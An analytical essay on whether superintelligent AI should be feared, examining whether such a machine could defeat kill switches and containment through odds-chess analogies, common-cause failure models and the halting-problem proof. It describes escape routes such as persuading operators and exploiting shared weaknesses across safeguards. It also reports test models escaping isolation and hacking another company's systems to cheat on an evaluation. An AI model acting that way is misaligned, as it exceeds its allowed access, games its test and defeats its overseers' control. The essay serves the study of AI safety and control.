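# Should superintelligent AI be feared? The argument that it could defeat any human fail-safe

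## Superintelligence, fail-safes and the argument for fear

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established the modern use of the word, defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field people care about. No such system exists yet. People in computing have long debated whether to fear one, and much of the disagreement is about whether its makers could stop it if it began to do harm.

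Superintelligence might arrive through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones again, so that ability rises faster and faster. The *singularity* is the point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast or too deeply for people to predict. Most writers have an intelligence explosion in mind as its cause.

A *fail-safe* is any measure meant to keep a system harmless when something goes wrong. In a household fuse, for example, a thin wire melts and breaks the circuit when too much current flows, whether or not anybody is watching. A *kill switch* is a fail-safe that stops a running system on command, like the emergency-stop button on a factory line. *Containment* is a fail-safe that limits what a system can reach or affect, as a locked laboratory keeps active viruses away from people they could infect. A kill switch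 fails if someone uses it too late or it no longer works, and containment fails if the builders missed a way out.

### From Turing to Russell

The idea of switching off a machine that outthinks people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. On 15 May 1951 the BBC's Third Programme broadcast a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing called "Can Digital Computers Think?" No recording survives, but the BBC's transcript and Turing's script do, according to Jones (2004) in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they did. He said they might control such machines "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

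Turing thus introduced the off switch to the debate as a concession. He did not claim that it would fail, and the harm he described was to human pride. He did not think the matter urgent either, saying that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He went further in a second talk from about the same time, arguing that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Another of his remarks in the May broadcast is more relevant to later worries. Douglas Hartree, another speaker in the series, had reassured listeners that a computer does only what its programmers order. Turing agreed, but added that nobody need suppose that "when we give it its orders, we know what we are doing".

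I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could become superintelligent. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. It might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His best-known version of the idea, from 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso is strange because it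 relies on the machine for the method of controlling it, which helps only if the machine is already cooperative. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that Good had not addressed the disturbing part, which was that the kind of machine he described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

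The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could restrain superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He imagined a prisoner in a house with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Over some years, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge objected to built-in rules because rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine plainly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

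The prisoner story appeals to intuition and concerns only speed. Vinge knew this was the weaker case. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up and given a thousand years of a dog's experience, would reach any human insight, and he thought the profound change would be a better kind of mind.

Most people now meet the argument in the form that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave it in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Perhaps the most common response he heard from AI researchers was that "we can always just switch it off". Russell replied that a superintelligent machine "will already have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it". It would do so because it could not achieve whatever objective people had given it once it was off, and this would not require a will to live. The general thesis that some means, such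 as staying in operation, serve almost any goal is called instrumental convergence. Russell compared relying on the off switch to planning to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, just by putting stones on the right squares.

### The argument in steps

In his answer, Russell claims both that the machine could defeat the switch and that it would have a reason to. Either claim could be true without the other, so they are separate premises in the following argument, which also includes what else the conclusion needs.

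1. People can build machines far more intelligent than themselves.
2. A superintelligence could anticipate and defeat any fail-safe people built. (The *capability premise*.)
3. A superintelligence would have reason to defeat them. (The *motive premise*.)
4. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would probably bring catastrophe. (The *harm premise*.)
5. The expected benefits of superintelligence do not outweigh this danger.

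Therefore people should fear superintelligence.

The argument needs both the capability premise and the motive premise, because a machine that could defeat every fail-safe but had no reason to would leave them all in place. The harm premise is a separate claim, since an unstoppable machine might be benevolent, which is how Good could list Utopia among the outcomes. The fifth step is needed because people knowingly take risks for large gains.

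The word "any" makes the capability premise very demanding, since one fail-safe that reliably held would refute it. But fear does not require certainty at any step. If someone gives each of the first four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. That is far more risk than anyone accepts from an aircraft or a power station. At 30 per cent a step, the chance is below 1 per cent. Two people who accept the same logic can therefore differ greatly in how alarmed they are, depending on the probabilities they assign.

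### Whether such machines can be built

The first step is hard to deny outright. Russell quotes a claim from a report by AI100, a long-running study of artificial intelligence, that superhuman robots are probably not even possible, and objects that the report gives no evidence. He asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Vinge had described some more careful doubts. One came from the philosopher John Searle and concerns whether a program could understand anything, but a machine that outplanned people without understanding would be no easier to stop. Another was the conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, in which case the computers of 1993 might have fallen short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If that were right, superintelligence could be a long way off, or might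 never come.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, disputed the concept of superintelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website, The Technium. He argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Nobody, he argued, can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, though its mind is dim in other respects. Kelly expected artificial minds to exceed people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better", just as two centuries of industry have produced no single machine that beats an average person at every physical task. He also argued that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind cannot match specialised ones at their own work.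 He doubted that intelligence can grow without limit, and asked why the ceiling might not lie at or just above the human level.

Russell answered that a machine could exceed human ability in every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter than a human even by Kelly's strict standard. He added that the argument for concern does not need such a strong assumption. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. That is "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, who survive because humans allow it.

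The argument rests mainly on the chimpanzee example, which shows that one species can control another's fate without beating it at everything. Kelly's point about trade-offs does not refute this, because a general machine could lose to some specialised machine in every field and still beat people in all of them. His point about limits is also weak. A superintelligence has to surpass humans but need not be infinite, and in Go, at least, the limit turned out to be above the level of the best human players. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), found his case unconvincing but denied that the singularity was imminent. The reply judged it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass human intelligence, quite possibly within the lifetimes of people now living.

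Part of Kelly's objection still survives. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings. They argue that measuring it with a single number requires arbitrary choices about which goals and settings matter most. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and below human level in others, sometimes with brilliant insights and startling blunders in the same domain. Their conclusion is much less reassuring than Kelly's. If they are right, a system could make a silly mistake and still have outstanding general intelligence, or get an excellent test score without having broad ability. Similarly, a strange intelligence trying to defeat a fail-safe might lack the one skill it needed to get free, or be strong at something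 nobody had thought to test.

The leading systems of December 2026 look strange in this sense. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates a model by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons on software tasks of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the uncertainty on the later figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week, on a revised set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Which model is best depends on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but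 not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Astra set a record in mathematics, where AI has lately settled long-open problems, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The models do worse at work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models, including the two newest and strongest, on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

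So nothing available today is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Whether an intelligence explosion could close the gap depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and did not measure how either model compares with using no AI. Newsroom America reports that another METR study, released in heavily redacted form in November, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

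An explosion requires each improvement to bring on the next one sooner, so a single doubling of the pace is not enough. The weakness in judgment may be holding this back, because choosing a new research direction is hard to train by trial and reward, and success at it is slow to confirm. Measurement is also falling behind in this area. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. The first step of the argument does not depend on an explosion, though. Ordinary progress would reach the same place more slowly, and no one has yet given a good reason why it should stop at the human level.

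## Whether greater intelligence would be enough to defeat a fail-safe

The capability premise is that a machine far more intelligent than humans could anticipate and defeat any fail-safe they had built. Bostrom argued for this in a TED talk by comparing humans with other species. "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity?" he asked, as IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reported, and he asked the same about the Neanderthals, who "certainly had reasons". He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary that foresees threats and plans around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better than humans.

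According to that report's headline, machine superintelligence "will have no off switch". Bostrom himself concluded only that "we should not be confident that we have this under control", and his example supports only this weaker claim. Chimpanzees did not design humans, never had a switch to press and could not have understood what one was for. Neanderthals had minds much closer to ours, but they did not build their rivals either. The makers of an AI system decide what it runs on, what it connects to and who watches it before it takes its first action. The example is good evidence that a cleverer species can end up in charge of a less clever one, but weak evidence about what happens when the less clever side sets the conditions in advance.

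### Predicting the winner without the moves

Sceptics often ask how a machine would get past a given fail-safe, and nobody can answer in detail. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why a person can still reasonably predict the outcome. If Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, played an ordinary grandmaster, a weak player watching could only guess each side's next move by looking for the best one, and would guess equally poorly for both. The weak player could still say with confidence that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that the friend will get there without being able to predict any of the turns.

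To make these predictions, the visitor has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. People easily overlook the last condition when they apply the reasoning to machines. Yudkowsky describes this knowledge as a relation between the driver and the city. A brilliant driver who had never seen the city, had no map and could not read the signs might miss the flight. A superintelligence would likewise need to know a good deal about the particular computers, buildings and people around it.

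Chess players can put numbers on this kind of prediction. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If the stronger player's rating is higher by *D* points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, the power is 0.01, and E is about 0.99. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, so a large enough gap makes the result almost certain. In practice, weaker players do somewhat better than the formula predicts, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

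Ratings are based on past games, though, and predict only games of the same kind, and nobody has a rating for defeating fail-safes. The formula also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces, whereas the makers of a superintelligence would start with control of the hardware and the power supply, and could act first.

### Chess with missing pieces

Robert Miles compared humanity's fight against a superhuman AI to an amateur's chess game against a grandmaster, which the amateur cannot expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested this argument with odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces to even up the game. The blogger is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, while the chess engine Stockfish 14 has a rating of about 3549. The Elo formula therefore gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning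 a game without odds.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces at every chance, which left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. When Stockfish lacked two bishops, the results were about even. When it lacked only a rook, titotal lost about twenty games before managing a draw, and needed some thirty more to get a win. titotal concluded that a large enough imbalance of resources will always make the task too hard, however intelligent the side with fewer resources is.

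An AI with no means of acting could not defeat a fail-safe, however intelligent it was. In the same way, even the best chess player cannot checkmate an opponent with only a king. Good containment would leave the AI with no means of acting, so nobody would need to outthink it.

But Stockfish is a poor model of a dangerous adversary. An ordinary engine looks for moves that hold up against the best replies. When it plays without its queen, every move loses to those replies, so its search does little to favor the confusing positions in which a human will go wrong. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a related problem in engines that already had some adaptation to odds. Searching more positions improved their play only up to about 800 per move at queen odds. Beyond that, their style came to resemble that of the strongest ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds chess. The paper's change to the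 search added about 150 Elo points to the engine's rating against humans online.

The engine was Leela Chess Zero, whose developers had trained versions specifically for odds games against people. Leela Chess Zero (2024) reported that the new version, playing without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, in games of fifteen minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. Komodo Dragon, an earlier engine, had won 3 games, lost 10 and drawn 8 in three matches against grandmasters at knight odds. Both engines started with the same pieces, but the newer one had learned to exploit the kind of opponent it would meet.

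Later opponents received larger advantages. The results below come from grandmaster Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela starts without | Human opponent | Time for each side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Leela won 14–2 |
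| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, with an average rating of 2166 over the games | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (even faster) | Drawn |

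Xiong has a blitz rating above 2700, and none of the other grandmasters who tried the queen-for-knight challenge came close to an even score.

These games give a rough estimate of how much skill a starting advantage can offset. From the Jerusalem games, the Leela Chess Zero team estimated that a person needs a rating of about 2400 for an even match in slow chess when the engine lacks a rook, and about 2600 when it lacks a knight. If a top engine's rating is about 3550, a rook makes up for a gap of roughly 1,150 points and a knight for roughly 950. Without the extra rook, a player 1,150 points behind would score on average about one point in 750 games. These figures are approximate because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents, and because the Jerusalem engine played at blitz speed while the humans took more time.

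The same rook is worth much less in a fast game. Leela, playing without a rook, won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty at three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. That corresponds to a rating of about 2909, nearly 600 points above its performance in the slow games. An extra knight also helped the American grandmaster Awonder Liang less in fast games. Leela Chess Zero (2025) gave his total as one win, seven draws and six losses, and all six losses came in the ten fastest games. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner would operate at a speed far beyond that of even the fastest of these games.

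Even with plenty of time, the humans had to play extremely well. Leela Chess Zero's analysis of the Jerusalem games used a standard accuracy measure that compares each move with an engine's choice. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The engine kept positions complicated, gradually reduced its deficit and waited for one serious error. People guarding a superintelligence would similarly start ahead but have to make almost no mistakes for as long as the machine ran.

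A starting advantage is also worth less to someone who cannot use it well. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player of international-master strength, about 600 to a decent club player, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. If people were more like the eight-year-old in a contest with a superintelligence, owning the power supply might help them surprisingly little. The advantage people need also grows as machines improve, so a safety margin that looks generous against one machine may be too small for the next. titotal, rated about 1100, easily beat Stockfish with an extra queen, but according to Leela Chess Zero, a person now needs close to international-master strength just to break even in blitz against its version without a queen.

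Humans' real starting advantage could be far larger than a queen. titotal imagined a rogue AI that people discover early, while it still depends on humans for electricity and computers, and that faces all the world's armed forces. titotal wrote that "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile", but also listed differences between the world and chess that favour the more intelligent side, including secret information, new technology and the chance to turn opponents against one another. A machine that expected to lose an open conflict could also avoid starting one. One reader objected that titotal's argument depends on catching the machine early, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence.

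People may also give up their advantage by coming to depend on AI. In the same TED talk, Bostrom pointed out that a system is hard to shut down once everybody depends on it, and asked where the off switch to the internet was. This is a problem even though the internet isn't intelligent and nobody designed it to resist its users. A company that lets an AI system run its payments, customer service and software gives up control gradually, usually for good commercial reasons. Designing the fail-safe first also has a drawback, since the makers must commit to it before they have seen how the machine behaves, and the machine may then be able to study what they built.

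### Why more safeguards help less than they seem to

If one fail-safe might not hold, developers can add others, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to it. How much the extra safeguards help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together only one time in ten billion. But if they always fail at the same time, all ten fail one time in ten, so they protect no better than a single safeguard.

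Real safeguards lie between these extremes. To estimate where, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Much of the early work on such shared failures came from the nuclear industry. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that the Greek letter β (beta) stands for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component at once. In a simple version, if each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is

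P = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The term βp is the chance of a common cause, and the rest is the chance that every safeguard fails separately. For three safeguards with p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.01 and the separate failures contribute 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The probability that all three fail is therefore about 0.011, compared with 0.001 if they were fully independent.

Adding more safeguards hardly changes this result. With ten, the probability that they all fail together is still 0.010, because the term βp does not depend on *n*. Making the safeguards less alike helps much more. If β falls to 0.01, the probability that three safeguards fail together is about 0.002, which is lower than any number of safeguards could reach at the old value of β.

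A β of 0.1 is not pessimistic. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in one international safety standard gives values from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for shutdown devices such as valves. An older checklist goes up to 30 per cent for the worst designs. Components fail together because of mundane things they share, such as design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Several safeguards around one AI system could easily share most of these. A single company might write them all, run them on its own computers and train the same few people to use them.

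There is some evidence that current AI safety methods overlap in this way. Dung and Mai checked seven methods for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which such methods might fail, including a sudden jump in ability and a system that only pretends to share its makers' aims. They found that the methods which fit easily into ordinary training shared almost all their weak points. For example, several depend on a judge, human or machine, finding it easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. All but one of the seven methods could fail if a system learned to behave well in training and then behaved differently elsewhere. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they examined training methods, not kill switches or containment. Their main lesson is that it makes sense to ask what could defeat a set of safeguards all together before counting them, and this applies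 to kill switches and containment too.

Another limit of the beta-factor model is that engineers developed it for accidents. If a house has three locks that open with the same key, rust and wear will rarely break all three in the same week, so a record of accidental failures would suggest a low β. But a burglar who finds the key can open all three. Accidents expose a shared weakness only by chance, whereas an adversary looks for one. If the adversary succeeds, β moves towards 1 and the chance of joint failure moves towards *p*, the failure rate of a single safeguard, which is 0.1 in the example. The value of *p* may also rise, since it measures how often a safeguard fails when nothing is trying to defeat it. The figure of 0.011 therefore applies to accidents, and the chance of joint failure against an intelligent opponent could be much higher.

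Human operators are an obvious place to look for such a weakness. If one person can relax the containment, silence an alarm and decide not to press the kill switch, all three safeguards can fail through that person, however different their machinery. A system that can persuade the operator does not have to break anything, and its reasons might even be good ones, like the useful advice in Vinge's story. Requiring several people to agree reduces the danger, but it helps less if they all get their information from the system or all work for a company that loses money for every hour it is off.

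### A flaw, access to it and time

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argued that intelligence is only one of the things a machine would need to defeat a fail-safe, although the case for the capability premise has so far relied heavily on it. Luuk works in computational science at the drug company Pfizer and at the University of Tartu. In Luuk's account, to get round a safeguard quickly, a machine must find a flaw in it, get the information and access needed to exploit the flaw, and act before people respond. Whether it can do each of these depends on how people built the system. High intelligence makes a flaw easier to find, but it cannot create a flaw that is not there or supply a physical connection that the machine lacks.

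Luuk illustrates the limits of intelligence with Archimedes, one of the most gifted thinkers in history, who did not discover relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the results of experiments that nobody would perform for another two thousand years, and no amount of intelligence could have supplied them. A superintelligence would start with everything its contemporaries knew, but it too would have to wait for evidence on some questions. Physicists, for example, predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

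Bostrom anticipated this sort of reply. Luuk reports his argument that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence, so withholding information would be an unreliable check. AI's recent successes with long-open problems in mathematics show how far reasoning alone can go in a field that needs no laboratory. Luuk grants that mathematics is an exception, but replies that a theorem gives no physical control until somebody builds something with it.

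Neither side's favourite examples closely resemble the problem of defeating a fail-safe. For that, a machine would need ordinary facts about one place, such as which computers share a network, who has the authority to approve an action and whether anybody is on duty at night. It would not need new physics. It might have read some of these facts in a manual, but it could not deduce the others from first principles. It would have to find them out by trying something or asking someone, and either could raise the alarm.

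Luuk also simulated how much intelligence speeds up a search. A searcher works through a pool of ideas, only some of them useful, and each idea takes a fixed time to test. The searcher picks the best available idea with probability *s*, which represents intelligence. Otherwise it picks at random and finds a useful idea with probability *r*. Its chance of success at each step is therefore s + (1 − s)r, so the smarter of two searchers can be faster by at most the ratio of their *s* values. For values of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is nine times, and in the simulations the speed-up ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times.

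Two other results are more relevant to fail-safes. When each test took a hundred times as long, as a physical experiment might, even a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time instead of about nine. When some steps required outside approval, the smarter searcher's advantage in a fast digital setting fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A forced delay slows a smarter searcher proportionally more, because it otherwise wastes so little time.

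The limit of nine deserves less weight than the effect of delays, because the limit follows from treating intelligence as a probability, which cannot exceed 1. The model does not account for a machine that thinks of better experiments or learns more from each result, and Luuk acknowledges that it leaves out discovery by reasoning alone. The effect of delays is more robust because it does not depend on how intelligence works. However, delays would only slow a takeover, which helps if people use the time to notice what is happening. Luuk asks whether a machine could take over within minutes to a couple of weeks, but a machine might be willing to take a year.

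Luuk proposes guarding against persuasion by ensuring that an AI cannot gain decisive power through a single conversation. Different people should hold different parts of the authority, confirm each other's identity independently and give important approvals through separate equipment. These measures directly address the shared weakness represented in the beta-factor formula. Luuk admits that commercial pressure works against them, because approvals are slow and customers want systems that can do more.

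The argument is weakest for purely digital systems, as Luuk also admits. Software can test thousands of ideas while a laboratory sets up one experiment, and a money transfer or a change of settings takes effect at once. This is a concern because AI systems are software, and so are most of their safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

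Many headlines called the models "rogue", but experts disagreed about the word. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected it. The system "was asked to do something, and it did it", he said, though it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. The disagreement matters for the motive premise but changes little for the capability premise, since the containment failed on either reading.

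The incident shows that a leading company's containment failed against models well short of superintelligence, but not that the best available containment would fail. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, she said, and the technology industry has a very different idea of what is safe. OpenAI had also loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacks, to measure their full ability. Hobbhahn asked what people should expect from much more powerful models, given this failure. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of such environments before and that nobody could patch every route a creative AI might find.

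Superintelligence does not seem to guarantee that a machine could defeat every fail-safe. Someone could defend this strict form of the capability premise by claiming that every complex system has a fatal flaw and that a superintelligence would always find it, but Luuk replies that this does not follow from superintelligence. The mathematical case against a perfect fail-safe is a separate matter. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a more intelligent machine would have a good chance of defeating the safeguards people are likely to build around a system they also want to use. A machine in the position of the lone king would be safe but of little use. Its owners will want to give it information, tools and contact with people, and it could use each of these to act. Anyone designing safeguards for such a machine should assume that it would find whatever they missed.

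### How wide the gap would grow

The size of the gap between machine and human intelligence matters as much as its existence. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can still expect to score about 9 per cent of the points, and a modest handicap on the stronger player can close the gap. If machines passed human ability slowly, people could test their safeguards against systems only slightly better than themselves and repair what failed, but they would have no such practice if the gap opened within days.

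The economist Joshua Gans, in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, gives a reason to expect an intelligence explosion to start slowly. The machine would face the same problem with its next upgrade that people face with the machine, because it would be creating something smarter than itself, whose behaviour it could not fully foresee and which might compete with it. It would want to test the upgrade first. It might stop improving altogether or look for a way to solve the control problem, which would slow the process. Gans, who first made the argument in a 2018 paper, concludes that people would probably have some time to respond.

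The argument works only if the machine can choose whether a more capable successor is built. Today people train each new model, and a company can build a better one without the old one's consent. Competition could keep companies doing so even if every machine involved wanted them to stop. A machine could also increase its power without designing a successor, by running more copies of itself or getting more computers. And it might find it easier than people do to control a successor, for instance if it could examine its own workings more closely than anyone can now. Gans allows for a solution to the control problem, and a machine that found one early would have no further reason to delay building a successor.

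Others have more general doubts about a sudden gap. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review of Bostrom's book, collects three of them. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks by using many separate tools, so there is no one place to improve it and a single project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds up its progress, which weakens the idea that AI working on AI must bring an intelligence explosion. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suggested that research might run into a "wall" of rapidly growing complexity, which could already limit human intelligence.

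Bengio has since become much more worried. At the 2023 debate that prompted Gans's essay, he argued that AI research poses an existential threat. In Gans's summary, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had completely surprised Bengio, and the field was moving so fast that people needed to take precautions at once. Hanson's point has held up better, since several companies remain close to one another at the frontier. But a fail-safe has to hold against the machine it contains, and equally capable machines elsewhere help its operators only if the operators can rely on those machines to work for them.

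Gans's argument is also less reassuring than it first appears. A machine that refused to build a smarter successor for the reason he describes would have concluded that it could not trust its own fail-safes to contain the successor. Since the machine would be a capable judge, its conclusion would be evidence for the capability premise.

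## Whether mathematics rules out a perfect fail-safe

Some computer scientists argue that it is mathematically impossible to build a fail-safe that a superintelligence could not defeat. If they were right, it would not matter how skilled the guards were compared with the machine. The best-known version of the argument relies on a theorem that Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without limit. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can take any program and its input and always determine, in a finite time, whether the program will finish. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this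 to watching a kettle, since waiting can confirm that it boils but not that it never will.

Turing proved that no such procedure exists. For any proposed procedure, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". Every procedure must therefore fail on some program, by giving either a wrong answer or no answer at all. Some programs are still predictable, such as the adding program, which clearly finishes.

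### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's result to AI. They define the *harming problem* as deciding, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. A solution would be a checker, Harm(R, D), that always returns TRUE or FALSE and is always right. They prove in five steps that no such checker can exist.

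1. Take any program T and input I, and suppose that someone wants to know whether T finishes.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I without any contact with the outside world and then does something certain to harm people.
3. HaltHarm gets to the harmful action only if T finishes. It is therefore harmful if T finishes and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Give HaltHarm to the perfect checker. TRUE means that T finishes, and FALSE means that it does not.
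5. The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input. Predicting the machine perfectly would then require predicting every program, so they conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

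The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will do harm. This limit would apply to a superintelligent guard as much as to a human one. But the paper's title claims more than that, partly because the paper defines containment in an unusual way. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and *allows it to act otherwise*. A sealed vault with no wires would fail this test, because it would also block harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't rule out a fail-safe that blocks too much, which most people who talk about fail-safes would accept.

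### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not depend on intelligence, since HaltHarm is a two-line program that has no goals and cannot plan. If the theorem showed that nobody could contain a superintelligence, it would show the same about a phone app. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones every day without any formal guarantee that an app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but their doubt rests on what such a machine might be able to do, not on the theorem. The capability premise is about a machine that gets past its guards, which HaltHarm does not do. A guard who doesn't know whether T will finish can still cut the power while it runs.

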